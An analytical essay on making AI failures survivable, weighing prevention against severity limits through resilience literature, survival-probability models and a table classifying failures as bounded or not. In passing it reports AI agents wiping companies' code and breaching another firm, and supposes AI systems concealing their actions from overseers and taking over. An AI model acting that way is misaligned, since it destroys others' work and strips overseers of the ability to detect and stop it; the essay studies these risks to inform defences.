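# Making AI failures survivable when exposure to them never ends

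## Frequency, severity and permanent exposure

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause harm. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) lists cases in which following an AI tool's advice led to a security breach, and others in which AI agents, programs that take actions on their own instead of only answering questions, wiped companies' code. Much of the work on AI safety tries to make such events rarer. Another strategy is to assume that they will continue for as long as anyone uses advanced AI, and to try to limit the damage each one does so that society recovers every time. A government or company can pursue both strategies, but they rest on different assumptions and call for different work.

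A town on the edge of a dry forest faces the same choice. The council can try to have fewer fires by inspecting wiring and banning campfires in August. It can also cut firebreaks, strips of bare ground that a fire cannot easily cross. Firebreaks don't change the number of fires, but they may keep a fire in one shed from spreading to the rest of the street.

From here on, a *failure* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or breakdown causes harm. This includes an agent misreading its instructions, a fraudster using an AI tool that works as intended, and an outage at a company that thousands of others depend on. *Frequency* is the expected number of serious failures a year. *Severity* is the total harm one failure does before people stop it and repair the damage. It includes harm during the repair period because a fire that lasts one night can leave a town without a school for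 three years. *Prevention* covers measures that make failures rarer, and a *severity limit* is a measure that caps or reduces the harm from a failure that happens.

A 1981 fire in Binghamton, New York, shows that a precaution can reduce the severity of an accident without reducing its frequency. Electrical equipment failed in the mechanical room of a state office building, and the fire spread toxic soot from a transformer's coolant through the whole building and into the streets. Lee Clarke, whose study of the accident Short (1990) reviews in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, noted that the contamination would have stayed in the mechanical room if the state had sealed the ventilation shaft. The state's own fire code required such seals, but the state had exempted itself. Sealing the shaft would not have prevented the fire, but it would have kept it small.

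Two places can have the same average losses even if only one of them can recover. Suppose one town of 500 houses has fifty fires a year, each of which destroys one house, while a second town of the same size has one fire in ten years that destroys everything. Both lose 500 houses in a decade, but the first can rebuild after each fire and the second has nobody left to rebuild. An *unrecoverable failure* is one that humanity does not survive, or after which it cannot restore its civilisation or its authority over its own future. Losing that authority includes cases where people are alive and perhaps comfortable but can no longer take back decisions that AI systems make for them. This definition is harsh, because a failure that kills many people counts as recoverable if the survivors can rebuild, but that is no reason to neglect prevention.

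*Permanent exposure* means that serious AI failures stay possible indefinitely.

### Resilience in ecology and public policy

The best-known precursor of this way of thinking is Holling's (1973) *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, which separated two properties that earlier work had conflated. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster and more smoothly it returns. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist. Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that lives on conifers in eastern Canada. It is very rare for decades, then breaks out and destroys much of the mature balsam fir. Spruce and birch survive in these forests because the outbreaks keep reducing the fir, which would otherwise crowd them out, so the forest persists even though its populations fluctuate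 widely.

Another of Holling's examples, a laboratory experiment, bears directly on the town. Researchers enclosed a predatory mite with the mite it eats and the prey's own food. When the animals could move freely, the swings in their numbers kept growing. When the researchers put up barriers, the interaction lasted. Holling's explanation is that animals from elsewhere could resettle a patch whose population had died out. Populations still died out in individual patches, but the barriers kept this from happening everywhere at once.

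In parts of the arid western United States, grazing and fire prevention let shrubs and trees such as mesquite replace grass. A 17-year experiment found that once the trees were dense enough to use up the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back. Fire prevention had helped cause a change that did not reverse by itself.

A record without visible failures can also mislead. Lake Michigan yielded around six million pounds of trout a year from 1898 to 1940, but by the 1950s the stock was close to extinction. Holling argues that fishing had slowly reduced the population's ability to absorb a shock, with no obvious sign of trouble, until a small number of invading sea lampreys was enough to make it collapse.

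It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A forest fire burns fuel that would have fed the next one, but nothing similar happens when an agent deletes a database. Small AI failures can protect against large ones only if people learn from them. The mite experiment applies more directly, since partitions can work on software as well as on animals. Resilience in Holling's sense also isn't necessarily good. The shrubland that replaced the grass is resilient, and a very bad political order could be too.

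Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, traces the word "resilience" from Holling's article into fields such as the protection of critical infrastructure. The best-known advocate of resilience in the study of public risk was the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of *Searching for Safety* (1988), he defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared. Banning certain drugs is an example of anticipation, while an industry's ability to invent new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience.

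In the town, the wiring code is a form of anticipation, and the fire brigade and the builders are forms of resilience. The firebreak falls somewhere between the two, because the council has to cut it in advance but doesn't need to know who will start a fire or when. This is the main attraction of severity limits for a technology whose failures are hard to foresee.

Wildavsky held that resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what is coming and when, know how to counter it and how much to do, and act on that knowledge. His deeper argument, which he called the rule of sacrifice, was that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Short accepted much of this but thought the conclusion went too far. He argued that Wildavsky's kind of trial and error leads to safety only if companies' short-term interests are compatible with it, and he found little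 evidence that they are. The errors may also harm people who gain nothing from the trials. Some damage, such as damage to the biosphere, may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

That last objection matters most for AI, and Wildavsky had acknowledged the problem ten years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society whose surroundings seem so precarious to it that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". A town can learn from kitchen fires, but not from a fire that destroys the whole town.

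The word *resilience* has since taken on several meanings. More than 50 experts gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and did not entirely agree. Backup specialists mean restoring a system after an agent corrupts it. Security teams mean treating agents as a new kind of identity to be managed, governance teams mean having proof for regulators, and infrastructure teams mean not depending on a single model. The OpenAI Foundation speaks of "societal resilience". Below, *resilience* has a similar meaning: the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. A company whose AI service never goes down is reliable, but that may do very little for the resilience of everyone else.

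### Why safeguards do not end accidents

The classic argument that some systems cannot be made free of accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and similar technologies. His *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, sorts systems by whether their interactions are linear or complex and by how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, two or more small failures can combine in a way that no designer imagined. For example, a part breaks while another happens to be out of order, and together they start a fire and disable the fire alarm. A tightly coupled system runs fast, nobody can easily stop it or isolate the broken part, and there is no alternative way to keep it going. Perrow argued that accidents are a normal property of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, whatever their safety devices. The devices can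 even contribute to accidents because each one adds complexity, and tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

Of Perrow's two dimensions, complexity explains why accidents keep coming as a surprise, and coupling largely explains how far they spread. A university is complex, but its accidents rarely become serious because it has time to spare and other ways to get things done. In the town, the gaps between houses provide that slack, and the council can widen them even if it can't foresee every cause of fire.

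A "normal" accident may be certain to happen eventually and still happen only once a century. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power operations, which had avoided catastrophe in conditions where he would expect it. These organisations' success suggests that great discipline can keep accidents very rare. It is doubtful that discipline would do the same for AI, because a carrier has one chain of command, whereas AI agents belong to thousands of separate firms. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

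Jackson applies Perrow's theory directly to those agents. Much of their promise lies in connecting them to systems that are already complex. They act at machine speed, and the world is more interconnected than it was when Perrow wrote. Jackson adds to Perrow's account that, with AI, the surprise may come less from two parts failing together than from an agent following what everyone took to be clear instructions and producing a result that causes failures elsewhere. He concludes that firms and governments should assume "a future of inevitable normal AI accidents".

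He describes four such futures, using fire as a metaphor. They range from occasional small blazes, where the benefits of AI easily outweigh the damage, to a firestorm in which actors suffer repeatedly from incidents that others caused. His main interest is competition between countries and firms, and he uses a simple notional model to show how persistent accidents affect it. Two rivals adopt the same AI, one later than the other, and the latecomer's accidents cost it 5 per cent less. In both middle scenarios the latecomer eventually overtakes the early adopter. The model holds each side's costs constant and proves nothing about real economies, but it shows why a modest limit on severity becomes more valuable when failures never stop.

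Jackson's forecast sounds more certain than his evidence warrants. By his own account, the incidents so far have done relatively little damage and have mostly hurt the people or organisations that caused them. Some of the 2026 agent incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI company Hugging Face, did affect outsiders. His forecast of frequent, serious accidents rests on the close resemblance between AI agents and Perrow's systems. Jackson also notes that looser coupling and more slack would contain accidents, but that many of the most valuable uses of AI depend on tight coupling and speed.

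Jackson says he is not arguing against prevention, and he sets catastrophe aside to study the futures in between. His argument therefore supports the claim that failures will continue, but leaves open whether society will survive all of them.

### Harm and ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and co-authors, uses a distinction between harm and ruin from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A system can recover from harm but not from ruin. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune cannot keep betting, and an extinct species does not recover. The paper calls ruin an absorbing barrier, meaning a state that a system can enter but not leave.

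Several recoverable harms are therefore not equivalent to one ruinous harm, even if the total damage is the same. A town can survive ten fires that each burn a tenth of it, if it has years to rebuild between them, but a single fire that burns the whole town ends it. Taleb and his co-authors measure harm by the destruction summed over the time it lasts, which makes a permanent loss infinite, and they conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when ruin is possible.

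Repetition matters as much as severity. A one in ten thousand risk of ruin looks reasonable if taken once, but whoever accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. Over enough repetitions the chance of ruin approaches certainty, at a rate that can be calculated exactly. This holds unless the chance of ruin per exposure keeps shrinking quickly enough. If each fire is sufficiently less likely than the last to destroy a town, the town can face fires for ever and still have a fair chance of never burning down.

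The argument is weakest where it treats ruin as infinitely bad. Almost any course of action, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of disaster, and if every such chance counts as infinitely bad, the method cannot rank the options. *The Precautionary Principle* avoids this problem by considering only harms that can spread through a whole system, and by treating some risks as practically zero because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. AI has no comparable record. But we can still distinguish ruin from other harm without relying on infinities, because some losses end the possibility of later gains.

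The same paper explains why most natural disasters are recoverable. Oceans, mountains, deserts and rivers stop a local shock from spreading, so even the largest forest fires stay small relative to the planet. Human activity has connected places that these barriers used to separate. According to the paper, the only acceptable way to manage a risk of ruin is to avoid the actions that could lead to it, or to change them until they can't. A severity limit is an attempt to make such a change. Where no such change is possible, a severity limit won't work, and safety depends entirely on prevention.

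### Whether the exposure is permanent

Permanent exposure is an assumption that nobody can prove. Jackson partly supports it. He hopes the risks will decline as the technology improves and its users gain skill, but he still expects accidents to persist. His forecast covers accidents in general, though, and a society would survive most of them.

Others expect the dangerous period to end. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes the present as an age of heightened risk that cannot last, since humanity will either bring the risk under lasting control or succumb to it. Some expect the danger from AI in particular to pass once researchers can make powerful systems reliably do what people intend, or once trustworthy systems can protect people from the others. Wildavsky believed more generally that societies grow safer even as they take on new hazards, because the new things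 bring more safety than danger. Short replied that much of the gain came from anticipation, as governments monitored public health and acted early.

The disagreement changes what the council should buy. If loggers will clear the forest within ten years, a decade of strict fire watch may be enough, and a firebreak that takes eight years to cut is poor value. If the forest is staying, the watch has to succeed every summer indefinitely, and the firebreak is worth far more than it costs. For failures that a society can recover from, assuming permanent exposure is the cautious choice, because a mistake would only mean some unneeded protection. The assumption is less clearly cautious if there is a real chance of an unrecoverable failure in the next few years, because money and people used to build firebreaks are not available to prevent that failure.

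## Calculating long-run survival odds

If serious failures never stop, a society's chance of lasting *T* years depends on how often they happen, *f*, and the share of them that are unrecoverable, *q*. *Recoverability* is 1 − *q*, so a *q* of 2 per cent means a recoverability of 98 per cent.

The simplest calculation assumes that failures arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that each has the same chance *q* of being unrecoverable, whatever happened before. Unrecoverable failures then also arrive at random, at an average rate of *fq* a year. This rate is the *yearly hazard*. Now divide the *T* years into *n* short periods. The chance of an unrecoverable failure in any one period is about *fqT/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − *fqT/n*)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

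survival over *T* years = exp(−*fqT*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

Suppose there is a serious AI failure every two years on average, so *f* is 0.5, and 2 per cent of these failures are unrecoverable. The yearly hazard is then 1 per cent. Over a century, the expected number of unrecoverable failures is one, and the chance of having none is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent.

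Halving the frequency of serious AI failures raises the odds of surviving the century to 61 per cent. Halving *q* instead has the same effect, because survival in this model depends only on the product of the two. This is easy to miss, since preventing half of all serious AI failures sounds like a much bigger achievement than raising recoverability from 98 to 99 per cent.

The equality applies only to survival and only to equal proportional cuts, which may have very different costs. It also depends on the assumptions above, some of which are unrealistic in ways that matter.

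### Recovery time

The assumption that society is in the same condition at each failure is doubtful. A town that lost its fire engine in April is in more danger from a fire in May. We can represent such changes with a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between a few states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the method through a model widely used for hospital patients. A patient is healthy, sick or dead, and can move between the healthy and sick states but cannot leave the dead state.

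For a society, the three states are intact, damaged and lost. Suppose serious failures still come every two years. A failure that hits an intact society has a 0.2 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, and otherwise leaves the society damaged. If the society is already damaged, the chance is 10 per cent. If recovery were instant, the society would always be intact when the next failure came, and its chance of surviving a century would be about 90 per cent.

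With an average recovery time of *R* years, the society spends about *fR*/(1 + *fR*) of its time damaged. If recovery takes three months on average, the society is damaged a ninth of the time and the yearly hazard averages about 0.64 per cent. If recovery takes two years on average, the society is damaged half the time and the yearly hazard averages about 2.55 per cent. For a society that starts intact, the exact solution of the chain gives a 100-year survival chance of about 53 per cent with three-month recovery and 8.5 per cent with two-year recovery.

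Frequency and recoverability no longer count equally. Starting from the two-year case, the exact results are:

| Change | Survival over 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| Halve the recovery time | 19% |
| Halve both unrecoverable shares | 29% |
| Halve the frequency | 43% |
| Cut the recovery time to three months | 53% |

Halving the frequency of failures now does more than halving the unrecoverable shares, because rarer failures also leave more time for repair. A smaller share of them then hit a society that is still damaged. This counts in favour of prevention, though the last row shows how much a large gain in recovery speed can do by itself.

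These results depend heavily on how much more vulnerable a society is while it is repairing damage. In the example, a failure is fifty times as likely to be unrecoverable if it hits during repairs. If it were only twice as likely (0.4 per cent instead of 0.2), survival would be about 86 per cent with the two-year recovery and 89 per cent with the three-month one, and few planners would spend much on faster recovery. So before investing in it, a planner should find out whether the last failure disabled anything that the next response would need.

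The chain also understates how long recovery takes. It has no memory, so a second failure during recovery doesn't lengthen the recovery. The hospital model has a related flaw. Patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die, but the model gives them the same odds as patients who fell ill yesterday. Suppose instead that a failure happens every two years on average and one set of engineers has to repair failures one at a time. With three-month repairs this makes little difference, since the society is damaged for an eighth of the time instead of a ninth. With two-year repairs, the backlog tends to keep growing and the society is hardly ever intact. Repairs must on average take less time than the gap between failures, preferably much less.

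### Heavy-tailed severity

*q* depends on how harmful failures get and on how much harm society can absorb and still recover, so nobody can set it directly. Some kinds of harm have a heavy tail, which means that very large events are rare but not nearly as rare as the ordinary ones would suggest. A simple version is the power law, in which the chance that a failure does more harm than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α, where α is the *tail exponent*. When *x* is ten times larger, failures that exceed it are ten times rarer if α is 1, but only about three times rarer if α is 0.5.

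If society can absorb harm up to some limit, *q* is the chance that a failure exceeds that limit. Raising the limit tenfold cuts *q* tenfold when α is 1, and by a factor of 3.2 when α is 0.5. In the first example, where *q* was 2 per cent and survival over a century was 37 per cent, this would raise survival to 90 per cent when α is 1 and 73 per cent when α is 0.5. To halve *q*, society has to absorb twice as much harm when α is 1 and four times as much when α is 0.5. Preventing half of all failures, whatever their size, halves the hazard in both cases, so the case for simply building bigger reserves weakens as the tail gets heavier.

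Reserves let society absorb more harm, but the tail continues beyond what it can absorb. A cap that always keeps harm below that level removes the rest of the tail, so the exponent no longer matters. For the town, reserves are a larger rebuilding fund and a cap is a firebreak that no fire can cross, though real firebreaks sometimes fail. If a cap doesn't hold in one out of twenty AI failures, and is as likely to hold in the worst failures as in mild ones, it reduces *q* by a factor of twenty. If it breaks mainly in the worst failures, it reduces *q* by much less.

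The exponent is also hard to measure. The standard estimate has a relative error of about one over the square root of the number of large failures on record. After 25 large failures, a best estimate of 1 is compatible with anything from about 0.6 to 1.4, so a tenfold rise in what society can absorb could cut *q* by a factor of four or a factor of twenty-five. These figures also assume that the largest failures follow the same pattern as those already on record, and there is little reason to be confident of that for AI. An agent that deletes one company's data and a system that takes over a power grid may not belong to the same distribution.

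### Constant, falling and unknown hazards

Any constant yearly hazard above zero eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival halves every 69 years. At 0.01 per cent it halves every 6,900 years, and after 100,000 years it is less than one in 20,000. Cutting a constant hazard a hundredfold multiplies the expected time before ruin by a hundred, but the chance of survival still approaches zero.

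The result is different if the hazard keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade. The hazards of all future years then add up to about 0.144, so the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−0.144), or 87 per cent. If the hazard halves only every fifty years, the chance is 49 per cent. The speed of the fall matters as much as the starting level. Learning from earlier failures is one of the few things that could make the hazard keep falling.

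*Scaling features of two special Markov chains involving total disasters* (2021) gives a general condition that determines how quickly the hazard has to fall for a system to have a chance of surviving for ever. At each step, the system either survives or suffers a disaster that sends it back to zero, and the chance of disaster can differ from step to step. If these chances add up to infinity, disaster is certain. If they add up to a finite number, the system has some chance of never suffering a disaster, provided that disaster is not certain at any single step. Suppose that the chance of disaster is a half at the first exposure, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. The chance of surviving *N* exposures is then 1/(*N* + 1), which is 1 per cent after 99 exposures and keeps shrinking. If the chances are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the chance of survival never drops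 below a half.

Hazards can also rise with age. In *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, Tony Harper found that civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE show Type I survivorship, in which most members of a population live to old age and then die within a fairly short span. Those civilisations were local, and other people carried on when they fell, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to humanity. But it does show that a constant hazard is a modelling choice, and that some alternatives are more pessimistic.

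Usually nobody knows what the hazard is. If it is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 200 years is the average of the survival chances under each hazard. These are 82 and 2 per cent, so the average is 42 per cent. Averaging the hazards first gives 1.05 per cent a year and a survival chance of only 12 per cent. This is too low because a society can be lost only once, so the high hazard can at most reduce survival to zero in its half of the cases, while survival remains likely in the other half.

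A society that still exists after 200 years should conclude that there is about a 98 per cent chance it faced the low hazard all along. The hazard would appear to have fallen from 1.05 per cent to 0.14 per cent, but the true hazard stayed constant, whether it was high or low, and the probability of survival still falls towards zero over time.

*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* converts the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*, which include a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, into rates that apply at each moment. These rates give a total risk of about 17.8 per cent over the century and, if they stayed constant, would leave a 14 per cent chance of survival after a thousand years. A commenter on the post objected that Ord's figures already include his uncertainty about the true rate, so ignoring that uncertainty exaggerates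 how fast risk accumulates for a world that has survived so far. The objection is correct, but its effect depends on the time horizon. In the example with two possible hazards, survival over ten years is 90 per cent by either method.

Over very long periods, expected survival depends almost entirely on the possibility that the risk is low. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion on the same forum, one participant pointed out that even a low probability of a low long-run risk can make the expected value of the future huge. By the same arithmetic, halving the 2 per cent hazard adds almost nothing to survival over a thousand years, because 1 per cent a year is still almost certainly fatal over that time, whereas halving the 0.1 per cent hazard raises expected survival from 18 to 30 per cent. Taken literally, this suggests working only on worlds that are already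 fairly safe. Over 200 years, however, halving the high hazard helps slightly more. Decision-makers should therefore fix the time horizon before comparing options, and should be suspicious of a plan that looks good at only one horizon.

### Losses that follow no catastrophe

The formula exp(−*fqT*) covers losses that begin with a failure. Humanity could also lose authority over its own future gradually, by delegating one decision after another, without any obvious disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out an accounting that includes such cases.

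Their existential outcome, *E*, covers roughly the same three losses as an unrecoverable failure (survival, civilisation and authority over the future) but requires no triggering event. They then take a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI, *C*, and write *p* for its probability and *Q* for the probability that humanity avoids all three losses if it happens. The total risk is

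P(*E*) = *p*(1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The first term is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that such a catastrophe is unrecoverable. The second covers losses that happen without a catastrophe. The equation follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds even if the parts are not independent, but it also contains no information about the world. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it, and they stress that even a correct figure for the first term wouldn't show that the catastrophe caused the loss.

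The second term caps the benefit of severity limits. In the example with a failure every two years and a *q* of 2 per cent, adding a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of gradual loss lowers survival over a century from 37 to 30 per cent. Even if every failure became recoverable, survival would not exceed 82 per cent. Better containment and repair do little to reduce the remaining 18 per cent risk, which depends on whether people keep the skills, legal rights and working alternatives they would need to reverse a delegation.

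*Q* requires avoiding all three losses, but an analyst can't simply multiply the separate chances of avoiding each one. That works only if the losses are independent, and a disaster that destroys industry probably also makes extinction more likely. Suppose each loss has a 90 per cent chance of being avoided. Multiplying gives a 73 per cent chance of avoiding all three, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70 per cent, if no two losses could happen together, to 90 per cent, if all three always happened together.

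Their most useful warning is that successful prevention can lower recoverability, the share of catastrophes that would be recoverable. If the chance of a catastrophe this century is 20 per cent, and nine in ten such catastrophes would be recoverable, the chance of an unrecoverable one is 2 per cent. A new safeguard then prevents two thirds of the recoverable catastrophes and a quarter of the unrecoverable ones. This leaves a 6 per cent chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1.5 per cent chance of an unrecoverable one. Recoverability has dropped from 90 to 80 per cent, even though the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe has dropped by a quarter. An official judged on recoverability alone would have to report this as a setback, and could improve the figure by allowing more recoverable catastrophes.

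The same problem affects the simple formula. Halving *f* halves the hazard only if prevention also halves the number of unrecoverable failures. If prevention stops only mild failures, *f* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while *q* rises from 2 to 4 per cent, and survival stays at 37 per cent. This is a serious possibility for AI, because the failures that are easiest to prevent are those that people have seen often. Preventing mild failures still helps if they would otherwise leave society damaged when a severe one arrives, as in the calculation with recovery times. Evaluators should therefore estimate the yearly hazard directly, along with the gradual losses, and use frequency and recoverability to explain changes in the hazard.

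### Markov models of collapse and recovery

In several larger models, civilisation can collapse and recover many times. Their definitions of success differ, and this affects their conclusions as much as the numbers they use.

Sasha Cooper's *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* presents the most detailed series of models, three Markov chains. Their states are stages of technology, plus extinction, which has no exit. The stages are preindustrial, industrial, a "time of perils" in which people can destroy their own civilisation, settlement of several planets, and settlement of other star systems. Cooper counts interstellar settlement as the good outcome and treats it as equivalent to lasting safety, so permanent stagnation is a path that never gets there. In the simplest chain, every civilisation at a given stage has the same chances, however many collapses came before. A second chain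 lets the chances change with each collapse, because each civilisation uses up the coal, phosphate and ores that are easiest to reach. In that case humanity has a limited number of attempts, and saving resources for later ones may matter more than rebuilding quickly.

The third chain follows progress through the time of perils year by year. Cooper uses it to show how a mild setback can add to long-run risk. If the chance of a major collapse is 0.2 per cent a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about two percentage points to the risk of collapse. If such a collapse would cut the long-run odds of survival by a fifth, the depression has reduced them by about 0.4 per cent. The depression does this damage by prolonging the dangerous period, which is possible only if that period has an end. Under permanent exposure, the harm from a setback lies in the fragility it causes.

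Cooper later turned the models into two calculators, described in *two tools for rethinking existential risk*. They compare the odds of eventual success now with the odds after a regression to preindustrial technology. Some of the runs use Cooper's own inputs and one uses those of David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED:

| Run | Odds now | Odds after regression | Cost of regression as a share of the cost of extinction |
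|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator, early estimate | 0.52 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Full calculator, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Full calculator, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 17% |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger's inputs | 0.62 | 0.45 | 27% |

A collapse that people survive is a loss in all of these runs. In the pessimistic one, the loss is nearly half as large as that from extinction, because the survivors would have to pass through the same dangers again with fewer resources. Sorting failures into recoverable and unrecoverable ones obscures this loss. A society can recover from a disaster in the ordinary sense and still face permanently worse odds, so *q* may be higher after each recovery.

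The table is much weaker as evidence about the actual odds. The full calculator needs around 65 parameters, and Cooper describes the inputs as guesses. Some defaults come from forecasts, economic history and surveys of expert opinion, but those sources contain guesses too. Cooper also lists the models' coarse treatment of AI as a limitation, and it is a large one for anyone interested in AI failures.

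To estimate how long a civilisation would be detectable from space, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. Every year a civilisation uses up part of its resources. It collapses if they run out or if a random shock arrives, which has a yearly probability between zero and 0.5 per cent depending on the scenario. It then lies dormant for a set number of years, up to 100 on average, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. In three of the futures, most or all runs never collapsed. In the other seven, every run collapsed, and civilisation was active for between 38 and 91 per cent of the time.

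They then varied one input at a time. The fraction of resources available after a collapse and how fast civilisation uses them up had the largest effects. Both had sharp thresholds, so a small improvement changed the outcome a great deal near the threshold but hardly at all elsewhere. The yearly hazard was the most influential input only in the scenario where it was highest. The length of the recovery had a more gradual effect.

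Recovery time matters little here, which seems to contradict the earlier calculation, where changing it raised survival from 8.5 to 53 per cent. The difference comes from the rules of the simulation, in which every collapse ends in a restart and a longer recovery delays that restart without adding danger. Blanco and colleagues call their random shocks existential hazards, but they measure the share of time that civilisation is running. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether it survives, although they do support the idea that what remains after a collapse matters more than its depth.

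Their inputs are guesses too. They took the growth rates from an earlier set of scenarios and derived the other values from each scenario's story. They assumed, for example, that autocracies recover faster than oligarchies because one ruler can coordinate from the top. They state that the values they gave each form of government for collapse depth, delay and recovery are "not based on empirical observation".

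Better data alone may not settle these disagreements. Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using three models of the hazard: a period of high risk that ends, a Markov chain with competing risks, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on technology and governance. He fitted all three to the same forecasts of extinction by 2100, from a forecasting tournament. Their median estimates ranged from about 1 per cent to about 49 per cent. This spread was wider than the uncertainty within any single model, and nearly all of it came from the choice of model. The only quantity he could tie to observation was the background rate of natural extinction, which does not measure the risk from AI.

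Some inputs to the survival calculation for AI failures are easier to learn about than others. People can count serious failures once they agree on what makes a failure serious. They can also measure recovery times for past failures and gather more data through exercises. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend studying narrow probabilities of this kind, such as the chance that operators detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still act on it, or that an attempt to stop it succeeds. They caution that recovery rates from local incidents are not direct estimates of the chance of recovering from a civilisation-scale disaster.

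The unrecoverable share, *q*, is the hardest to estimate, because a society that is still keeping records has never had an unrecoverable failure. If all *n* serious failures so far were recoverable, then *q* is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the failures are independent and of the same kind. Showing that *q* is below 2 per cent would therefore take about 150 recoveries, or three centuries at one serious failure every two years. If *q* were in fact 2 per cent, a society would have about a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long.

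## Deciding which AI failures can be bounded

Planners can't wait for unrecoverable failures to happen to learn how common they are, so they have to study how each kind of failure works. Some failures have a natural limit on the harm they can do. For example, an agent that can reach only one company's records can destroy only those records. Other failures have no limit until someone builds one, and for a few, experts disagree about whether anyone can. A failure is *bounded* if society could recover from even its worst plausible version. Planners can rely on severity limits for bounded failures, but they have to rely on prevention for the rest.

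### Three questions to ask of any failure

If a failure can get out of hand, intervention can bound it only if people notice and stop it while they can still repair the damage. Suppose the damage becomes irreparable *D* hours after the failure starts, and people need *n* hours to notice the failure and another *s* hours to stop it. Then *n* + *s* must be less than *D*. Advanced AI can worsen all three numbers. A fast system reduces *D*, and a system that conceals its actions increases *n*. A system that hospitals and banks depend on increases *s*, because switching it off does damage of its own and officials will hesitate.

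*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between two ways of stopping an AI failure, which are preventing the system from doing further harm and interrupting a harmful process that it has already started. If someone used a model to design a pathogen that caused an epidemic, switching off the model would not stop the epidemic.

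The planner should also consider whether people could restore what they lost. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harmful process to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones on the floor. Repairing the harm already done is separate work, and sometimes it is impossible. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can reverse a death. Even if society would recover, the planner should record what the victims could never get back. Otherwise the record won't distinguish a disaster that kills a million people from a long power cut.

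If people could repair all the damage an AI failure would do if it ran to its end, the failure is bounded, and it doesn't matter much whether they notice it in time. Otherwise, they have to notice it and stop it before the damage becomes irreparable. If they can't do both, prevention is the only protection.

The answers should describe the worst plausible version of the failure, since the typical version is a poor guide when harm has a heavy tail. They also must not depend on anything the failure could disable. Engineers on Earth could send software updates to fix faults on NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with the lander's ageing battery, and it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. No later update could reach the lander, and NASA never regained contact.

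### Six cases

| Failure | Would anyone notice in time? | Could anyone stop it? | Could people restore what they lost? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's data | Often not, since deletion can take seconds | Rarely midway, though it ends by itself | Yes, from a copy the agent cannot reach | Bounded if such a copy exists |
| A model that a whole sector uses goes down | Yes, at once | Yes, by repairing it or switching to something else | Mostly | Bounded if the sector can work without the model for long enough |
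| AI-assisted cyberattack | Sometimes, since intruders hide | Usually, by disconnecting systems | Data and services yes, stolen secrets no | Bounded for one firm, doubtful for a power grid |
| Engineered pandemic | Probably only after it has spread | Slowly and in part | Society probably, the dead no | Not reliably bounded |
| Takeover by an AI system | Uncertain, since the system may conceal its plans | Only before it is strong enough to win | No | Unbounded once it succeeds |
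| Gradual loss of human authority | With difficulty, since there is no event | Yes at first, at a rising cost | Only while skills and alternatives last | Bounded early, unbounded late |

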